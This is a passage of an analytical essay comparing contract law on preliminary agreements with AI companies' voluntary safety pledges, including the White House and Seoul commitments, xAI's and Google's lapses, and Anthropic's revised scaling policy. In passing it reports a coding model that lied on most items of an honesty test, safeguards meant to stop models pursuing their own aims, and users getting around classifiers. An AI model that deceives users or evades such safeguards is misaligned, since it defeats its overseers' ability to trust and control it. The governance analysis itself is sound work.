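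Yet a federal court in New York awarded expectation damages in a 1991 case about a loan for a geothermal business. The preliminary agreement fixed the amount, the interest rate and the repayment schedule, so the court could calculate what the lender lost when the borrower insisted on a lower rate. Valihura accepts that award because the sums were certain. In the SIGA case, she objects that profits from an unfinished drug are guesswork, and that Parsons had said so himself in 2011 on nearly the same evidence.

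This makes the dispute narrower than it looks. Most of the courts that refuse expectation damages worry about proof, and the more terms the parties have settled, the less there is to prove. But Valihura has a point about the drug, because the judge's corrections cut the expert's figure by almost 90%, which suggests that it depended heavily on assumptions. Still, SIGA was in a poor position to call the profits imaginary when it had walked away from the deal because it expected them.

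Hwang questions whether the threat of damages is what makes parties keep their word, since they deliberately mark term sheets "non-binding." Her explanation, deal momentum, seems right for ordinary deals, but in the SIGA case the momentum disappeared. SIGA cooperated while it was short of money and stopped once it could manage alone. Moral pressure and the prospect of working together did not hold it to the terms. The contracts did not fully hold it to them either, since PharmAthene won damages but never got the drug.

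### The English approach

PharmAthene might well have lost in England. In *Walford v. Miles* (1992), a couple named Miles were negotiating to sell a photographic processing business to the Walfords for £2 million. The Mileses agreed to stop dealing with other buyers if the Walfords produced a letter from their bank confirming they had the money. The Walfords produced the letter, but the Mileses sold to someone else.

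The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to enforce the agreement. Lord Ackner reasoned that a negotiator is entitled to pursue his own interests and to threaten to walk away, so a duty to negotiate in good faith is "unworkable in practice". A court would also struggle to decide when a party had a proper reason to stop. The Walfords kept only £700, for expenses a misrepresentation had caused them.

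Ackner accepted that a promise *not* to negotiate with others, which English lawyers call a lock-out agreement, can be binding if it lasts for a fixed period and the other side gives something in return, but the Mileses' promise had no end date. A year later, in *Pitt v. PHH Asset Management*, the Court of Appeal enforced a two-week lock-out that the seller of a cottage had given a buyer. A judge can easily tell whether a seller dealt with someone else in those two weeks.

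English judges have since shown some unease about the rule on good faith. In *Petromec v. Petrobras* (2005), Lord Justice Longmore suggested that a court might enforce an express duty to negotiate that formed part of a larger binding contract. SIGA made promises of that kind, so an English court today might be more willing to enforce them than the Walfords' bare agreement. But Longmore's suggestion was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind later courts.

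Under the English distinction, AI companies' promises not to do something would be easier to enforce than their promises to make an effort. "We will not release the model for 30 days" is much closer to an enforceable lock-out than "we will work with governments in good faith on safety".

### Applying the contract tests to an AI safety pledge

Suppose Corvane, a fictional frontier developer, publishes a safety framework in which it promises to give outside testers 30 days with each new model before release, and to withhold the model if the tests show it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Corvane calls the framework voluntary and reserves the right to revise it. It then releases a model after ten days of testing. Could anyone sue under contract law?

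| Element | PharmAthene's case | Corvane's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| A counterparty | PharmAthene, which lent SIGA $3 million | Missing |
| An intention to be bound | Yes, in two signed contracts | Probably missing |
| Settled terms | Yes: licence, fees and royalties | Partly present |
| A final agreement to negotiate towards | Yes, the licence | Missing |
| A provable loss | Yes, profits from the drug | Missing for most people |

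The most serious gap is the lack of a counterparty. A contract normally needs an exchange, but the public has given Corvane nothing for its promise, and a government that welcomes the pledge at a summit usually hasn't either. This could change if Corvane signed a contract with a large customer or investor that required it to follow its published framework. That clause would do for the framework what section 2.3 of the loan agreement did for the term sheet, even if the framework was still labeled voluntary. But the right to sue would normally belong to the customer or investor, who could also agree to drop the requirement.

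To decide whether parties intended to be bound, American courts look at the wording of an agreement, its context, how much it leaves open, the parties' conduct and what is customary in that kind of deal. Choi and Triantis note that even a company's internal messages can count. The word "voluntary" and the right to revise both suggest that Corvane did not mean to create a legal obligation. The footer on SIGA's term sheet suggested the same, but PharmAthene could also point to two signed contracts, which Corvane's critics do not have.

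Corvane does better on *settled terms*. A judge could count the 30 days and could probably work out whether a test had taken place. The threshold for biological weapons would be harder to apply, since experts may disagree about how much help a novice would get. Many real frameworks use looser wording, which would be even harder for a judge to apply.

Corvane's pledge can't be a Type II agreement, because there is no final agreement for Corvane to negotiate towards. The pledge could still be enforceable, since a promise to test a model for 30 days is already complete, and a court could enforce it as an ordinary contract if somebody had given Corvane something in return. The term sheet is a slightly misleading comparison in this respect, because PharmAthene needed SIGA's cooperation to finish a contract, while Corvane could keep its promise without anyone's help.

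Finally, a claimant would need a *provable loss*. If Corvane releases its model 20 days early and nothing goes wrong, the public has borne a risk, but nobody has suffered a financial loss that a court could compensate. If the model does help someone cause a disaster, the victims would probably sue for negligence over their injuries rather than over the broken promise, though they might cite the pledge as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

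### Whether promissory estoppel could fill the gap

Promissory estoppel makes a person liable for a promise that others reasonably relied on, even if nobody gave anything in exchange, so it might apply even without a contract. Under the usual American test, the claimant must show that there was a definite promise, that the promisor should have expected people to act on it, that the claimant reasonably did so to their detriment, and that enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice.

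PharmAthene won on this ground at first. According to Potter Anderson's *PharmAthene, Inc. v. SIGA Technologies, Inc*, the trial court found that PharmAthene had made the loan and helped run SIGA's operations in reliance on a promise that it would have a chance to control the drug. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that finding in 2013 because valid contracts already covered the promise, so PharmAthene had to sue under those contracts. An AI pledge usually has no such contract behind it, so this obstacle would not arise.

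It is hard to rely reasonably on a promise when its maker has openly reserved the right to change it. Most people also do nothing differently because of a safety framework. They may feel safer, but they would struggle to identify a loss from relying on it.

Outside testers probably have the best claim. Imagine that Corvane publicly promises a small testing firm 30 days of access to its next model, and the firm hires six engineers and turns down other work to prepare. If Corvane then releases the model without giving the firm access, the firm can show that Corvane made a specific promise, that the firm responded predictably, and that it paid wages as a result. A business customer that rebuilt its products around Corvane's model because of the pledge might have a similar claim, unless its contract with Corvane already covered the subject.

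Such a claimant would most likely get money. *Court of Chancery Imposes Remedies for Breach of Obligation to Negotiate* (2011) reports that the trial court in the SIGA case recognised that estoppel can support an award of the claimant's expected gains, but judges may limit the remedy to what justice requires. For the testing firm, that could be its wasted wages. It would be much harder to persuade a judge to order Corvane to withdraw a model or stop developing the next one. The firm would face a further problem in England, where promissory estoppel generally works only as a defence, not as the basis of a claim, a rule that goes back to *Combe v. Combe* (1951).

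Legislators who put off regulating because companies have promised to behave may rely on safety pledges more than anyone else. Their reliance could matter far more than a testing firm's wages, but a court would not compensate them for it. If a company breaks its promise, their practical remedy is to pass the law they postponed.

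## The pledges made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024

Companies that signed the 2023 White House pledge agreed to eight open-ended duties. Companies that signed a pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to similar duties and also to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Ten companies eventually signed both pledges, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether specifying a document and a deadline makes a voluntary promise easier to keep.

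### The eight White House commitments

Seven companies signed on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024 and brought the total to 16. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promise to:

1. have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous abilities and other flaws ("red-teaming");
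2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and dishonest staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models;
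7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of these pledges has a deadline. Ee and O'Brien also note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect decisions to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious problem in testing and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its pledge.

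The promises about particular models cover only the most powerful ones, and the White House changed the definition after two months. In July 2023 a model counted if it was more powerful overall than anything the industry had released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without those promises applying to it. From September a model counted if it was more powerful than its maker's best existing model. The new definition covered companies behind the frontier but still excluded any model weaker than its maker's best, however many people used it. OpenAI relied on a similar distinction in 2025, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

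### Whether the "until regulations" clause stands in for a definitive agreement

The companies said they intended to keep the White House commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This is the closest either pledge comes to providing for a definitive agreement. It works a little like an integration clause, except that a future law, rather than a later contract, would replace the pledge. The White House described the pledge as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", so it apparently saw it as a step towards something firmer.

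But none of the signatories promised to help produce the law, to support a bill, or even to refrain from lobbying against one. Unlike SIGA, they had no duty to negotiate in good faith. The White House could not promise a federal statute either, because only Congress can pass one. The arrangement resembles a term sheet that lasts until a third party decides to write the contract.

The incentives also differ, because a founder must reach a definitive agreement to get the investor's money, while a company that prefers a pledge to a statute loses nothing if the statute never comes. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether the commitments would contribute to regulation or block it.

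The clause would also be hard to apply, because it leaves open whose regulations count. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that New York now has a law on safety frameworks similar to California's Senate Bill 53. A company might argue that those laws have ended its pledge. A critic could reply that a law about safety frameworks does not cover watermarks or cancer research, and nobody is responsible for settling the dispute. The word "intend" gives companies another way out, since a company that changes its mind has not obviously broken a promise.

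The companies' pledge has so far outlasted the Biden administration, which obtained it. The government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the pledge. In March 2026, according to Gallagher, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. The clause therefore sets a condition for the pledge to expire but no date, and it does not serve as a definitive agreement.

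### What the White House signatories could show by the end of 2024

Jennifer Wang and colleagues published the most thorough check on the White House pledge in August 2025, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

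The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results section. The averages differ because the paper gives Palantir no marks in one place and full marks in another. With either score for Palantir, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a mark.

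A low score here may reflect secrecy. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish evidence, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help people get past them. Some signatories also develop few models, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% measures how much outsiders can verify, and the weights may or may not be much safer than it suggests.

Other scores are probably too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for identifying AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies got the marks without making any such models. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got its mark for child protection because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

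The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge. All 16 reported what their models can do, but they would presumably have done so anyway to sell the models. None earned the mark for helping citizens understand the technology. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. This is close to Hwang's view that people who sign term sheets mostly agree to what they already expect to do.

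The history of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, supports the same conclusion. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the July announcement, and it helped them keep their promise to share information. They had probably planned it before they signed, since five days would hardly have been enough to create it, but the talks with the White House may have sped up their work.

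Sharing information with the government is a more demanding test, and only OpenAI and Anthropic passed it. Both signed a separate memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time. The original duty was vague, but it led to a result outsiders could identify once a company and an agency had written a more specific document.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

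On paper, the Seoul pledge linked test results to decisions about release, filling the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found. The UK government announced the pledge, with 16 signatories, on 21 May 2024 in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

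Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

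Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". This is like a term sheet that lets the founder fill in the price after the investor has signed. The companies did agree that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The pledge also lets companies change their "approaches" as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. Those approaches include everything in the pledge's eight numbered paragraphs, the fourth of which contains the promise not to develop or deploy. Read literally, the pledge would let a company drop even that promise if it publicly explained why.

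The Seoul text has no clause saying that the commitments last until regulations take effect, though some supporters expected laws to follow. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said in the UK government's announcement that the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

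### Who published a safety framework

Four more companies joined before the Paris summit: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. The UK government added them to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which of the 20 companies have published a framework.

| Result | Companies |
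|---|---|
| Framework out by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| Draft in February 2025, full version in August 2025 | xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks from frontier models | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Nothing by June 2026 | Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

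IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The June 2026 entries come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had seven experts grade nine companies. The index did not cover the four companies in the row above, so one of them may have published a framework since December 2025.

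Some companies that published nothing had expressed enthusiasm in Seoul. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of a "crucial responsibility" to ensure safety, and later signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

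Mistral, which came last in the index, complained to Axios that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. It argued that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That might justify an unusual framework, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has none, since Meta has also released open-weight models and has published a framework.

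A published framework does not always contain what the Seoul signatories promised. METR's comparison includes three elements central to the pledge: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. Only six of the 20 signatories (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published a framework with all three. Cohere's framework had none. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause unilaterally.

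The companies could have written better frameworks by adopting practices their peers already used. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer that adopted the best of these practices would score 54% on their criteria, three times the median.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI published a draft in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, but Gallagher describes it as mostly placeholders. The company then set itself a deadline for the final version, which Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, gives as 10 May. The date passed with no framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, noticed, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, brought the lapse to a wider audience. In July, still without a final framework, the company released a new flagship model and no safety report to go with it, according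 to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

xAI (2025) finally issued its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August, three months after its own deadline and six months after the one set in Seoul.

Whether xAI missed the Seoul deadline depends on whether its February draft counts as a framework, and the pledge named nobody to decide that. METR included the document among twelve policies in March 2025 but marked it as a draft. The Seoul signatories had promised to "demonstrate" through their frameworks how they were meeting their commitments. xAI could not show much of this with a document full of placeholders, so the critics who say it missed the deadline seem to have the better argument.

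The final version led to a new dispute within a week. According to Gallagher, it barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. xAI then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher disagrees, because coding models often act with some independence, which arguably makes loss of control a greater danger. xAI could also point out that the framework introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones the company "may utilize".

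A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI may have trained the model to meet the limit, which would suggest the framework had some effect, but a single result so close to the limit is weak evidence. xAI (2025) published another framework at the end of December, this time stating that it complied with California's new law.

### Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

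Google had a framework well before the Paris deadline. Its trouble came from another promise, to publish reports on what its models can do. Such reporting was one of the eight White House practices that the Seoul signatories had reaffirmed, but neither pledge set a deadline for the reports.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it available to all its free users within days. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that there was no safety report yet because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model went into full production. The company published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed results, which reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements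 in areas such as hacking.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". They objected to the delay, the thin first model card, and Google's refusal to confirm whether government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the ones from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it. It also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

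Google has a reasonable defence of the delay itself, since publishing the full report 34 days late doesn't clearly break the wording of either pledge. Fortune (2025) judged that the White House pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that pledge didn't require signatories to publish their reports by release day. In Seoul they promised to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. The delay still defeated much of the purpose of the report, because outsiders could not check the tests before millions of people were using the model.

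Google's other arguments are weaker. The White House commitment applies to "public releases", and a model that hundreds of millions of people can use is public even if its maker calls it experimental. The Seoul signatories also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help assess their models. Google's report of 28 April mentioned only "third-party external testers", without naming them.

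The parliamentarians asked Google to specify terms that both pledges had left unspecified. They wanted it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their work.

Other companies besides Google published late or published little. OpenAI published its report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing the tool, and Nolan describes Meta's model card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's first one.

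### Whether a named document and a date made the difference

The deadline probably led some companies to write frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. By March 2025 there were twelve, including xAI's draft, and nine months later there were still twelve. If companies had been writing frameworks for reasons unrelated to the summit, the number should have kept rising after the February deadline.

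Meta's record also suggests that companies keep pledges with deadlines better than open-ended ones. Meta published a framework in time for the Paris summit, but that spring it released Llama 4 with a model card that safety researchers criticised as too thin. However, reporting on safety is more demanding, because a company can publish a policy once but has to report on every major model, often in a hurry.

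A date also makes it easier to check who has kept a promise. The Midas Project could tell that xAI had missed its deadline, and METR needed only a list to show which Seoul signatories had published something. By contrast, Wang and colleagues needed 480 separate judgements to assess the White House pledge, and their two scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of them.

But the kind of company that signed seems to matter at least as much as the form of the promise. Eight of the ten companies that signed both pledges published a safety framework, and they averaged about 68% in the White House study. The other two, IBM and Inflection, averaged 45%. Ten companies are too few to prove anything, and IBM scored higher than Cohere and NVIDIA, which did publish. Still, the pattern fits the idea that companies with large safety teams and a strong interest in their reputation for safety tend to keep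 both kinds of promise. Some of them had nothing new to do for Seoul, since Anthropic had published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI had adopted one by the end of that year.

Comparing signatories with companies that never signed does little to show whether signing had an effect. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, seven signed in Seoul, and five of those published a framework. The two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have not published one, but both are Chinese, and Zhipu, the only Chinese signatory in the index, has not published one either.

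The deadline had much less influence on what the companies wrote or how they behaved afterwards. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The same month, Google released an update to its Deep Think system that more than doubled an earlier Gemini 3 model's score on a reasoning test. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but the company at first said the existing evaluations still applied. It later said it had run additional tests.

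Disputes of this kind are possible only because the companies published frameworks that outsiders can compare with the companies' conduct. The Seoul pledge has no second deadline for revising a weak framework or supplying a missing one. A founder can go to another investor once a no-shop expires. The governments that had obtained the pledge had no such alternative when the Paris deadline passed, and the companies without a framework remained signatories.

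## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. The promise was the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any frontier developer. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. The company now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and promises to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

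The promise became harder to keep after Anthropic made it, which makes it an informative test of whether a voluntary pledge binds.

### The promise and its exceptions

The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. Once a model could do something dangerous, such as help a person make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed the next level of safeguards and had to wait if they weren't ready. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the original policy, which said Anthropic would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not follow its own safety procedures.

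The first version made an exception for an "extreme emergency". According to Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0 widened the exception in October 2024. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic would then have to invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

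Anthropic could also amend the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors, but the Trust cannot veto them. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

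| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for careless rivals; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Weaker requirement to protect models from the company's own staff |
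| 3.0 | February 2026 | End of the promise to pause; new goals, reports and commitments about competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarification that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research |

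Some early amendments followed small lapses. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of tests three days late in 2024. It then doubled the time allowed between tests, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

The two amendments of 2025 are more awkward for the company. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for the level after ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025 and first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. That may be right, but the company eased the standard just as it had to meet it.

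### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

The ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence that the policy affected what Anthropic did. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it developed "classifiers" to comply with the policy. These are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low.

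Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. He believes the company would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy. The classifiers required work from many teams with other priorities. They had to run cheaply on live systems, customers complained when they blocked harmless requests, and some customers wanted exemptions. A published goal gave the people responsible for safety a reason to insist on the work. Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth the effort. He works for Anthropic, but he was arguing for a major change to the policy, so he had less reason than usual to exaggerate what the old version achieved.

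The safeguards also had a serious flaw. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that summer that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. It therefore revised its assessment of the past risk from ordinary chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low".

The policy never caused Anthropic to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, opened a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to do so. Mowshowitz reports that by April 2026 the market price implied a chance of about zero. The policy seems to have influenced which safeguards Anthropic built, and how soon, much more than whether it kept building stronger models.

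### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Many of the old promises became recommendations. For example, Anthropic had promised to eventually protect its models against theft by hostile states. It now recommends that level of security to every frontier developer but does not promise to reach it alone.

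The new version also removed the escalating safety levels for future models. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursued harmful aims. Williams and Freund note that the new version drops this requirement too, although the new risk reports may cover some of the same ground.

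Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer and an anonymous channel for staff to report violations. But Williams and Freund point out that the policy no longer makes clear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet these remaining commitments.

One of the two main additions was a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists goals for the coming months and years, such as finding unusual ways to keep models secure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which the company will grade itself. By April the company had met two of them, one of which was to launch the security projects.

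Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. They also cover some models that only its own staff use. Anthropic can admit that a risk is high without being committed to stopping, but it has to explain why the benefits justify the risk.

### The three commitments about competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that apply only if rival developers are in a stated position. Two of them could delay a model.

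| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | A strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| Competitors are careful | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it has caught up |
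| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is much better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose that Anthropic and two competitors each have a highly capable model, and only one of the competitors can show that its model is safe. Neither of the first two commitments applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic would have to try to copy any better safeguard that was affordable, but could release its own model in the meantime. Appendix A therefore requires no delay in the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race with at least one careless developer.

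The bar for a "highly capable" model is also very high. Anthropic would have to conclude either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research had probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if AI would normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both extra computing power and more efficient methods, it would have to improve about 81-fold (9 × 9). A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not trigger the first two commitments unless it also met this test.

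Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February. Under version 3.4, steady or slowing overall progress does not meet the test based on the pace of progress, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a fair aim, but the company writes the condition for its own promise, can later change it, and then decides whether a model has met it.

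The second commitment resembles the lock-up in a venture term sheet, which also applies only if others accept the same limit. An investor can check who has signed a lock-up, but Anthropic would have to judge whether its competitors' safety arguments were sound, often without seeing their models or tests. Karnofsky sees the appendix mostly as a signal of the company's intentions and doubts it does much good or harm.

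OpenAI starts from the opposite default. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

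OpenAI's clause is close to the exception in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, but it is stricter on paper than Anthropic's second commitment. The difference matters most when nobody knows how careful a competitor is. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it has good evidence that the competitor isn't careful, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has good evidence that its competitors are. However, OpenAI applies the clause to itself and can rewrite its framework too.

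### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would fall behind and lose the ability to do useful safety research on the most advanced models. It conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

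Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible to meet. The company's announcement cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to reach even the lower security standard it would soon need without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years.

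A pause might not have persuaded anyone else to stop, because the evidence of danger was unclear. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not easily argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, and the results were ambiguous. Karnofsky feared that pausing on such evidence would make a company look alarmist and mainly help its rivals raise money and hire staff.

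Karnofsky also argues that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. The company might have had to stop work for a long time if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

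Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which it called a "living document". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn.

The argument about competitors is persuasive but doesn't fully explain the change, because version 2.0 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a careless rival was about to overtake it. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first. Anthropic might answer that a rival a few months behind is nearly as worrying as one that is ahead.

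The argument that the old promise distorted judgement is good evidence that it had some force, because nobody would have felt pressure from a promise they expected to ignore. The new version only partly removes the problem, because Anthropic still decides whether its own models are "highly capable", and a finding that they are could lead to a delay and an outside review.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

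Critics mostly accept that Anthropic had the formal right to change the policy, but they object that its staff had described the promise as much firmer. Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses, who had himself tied to his ship's mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens.

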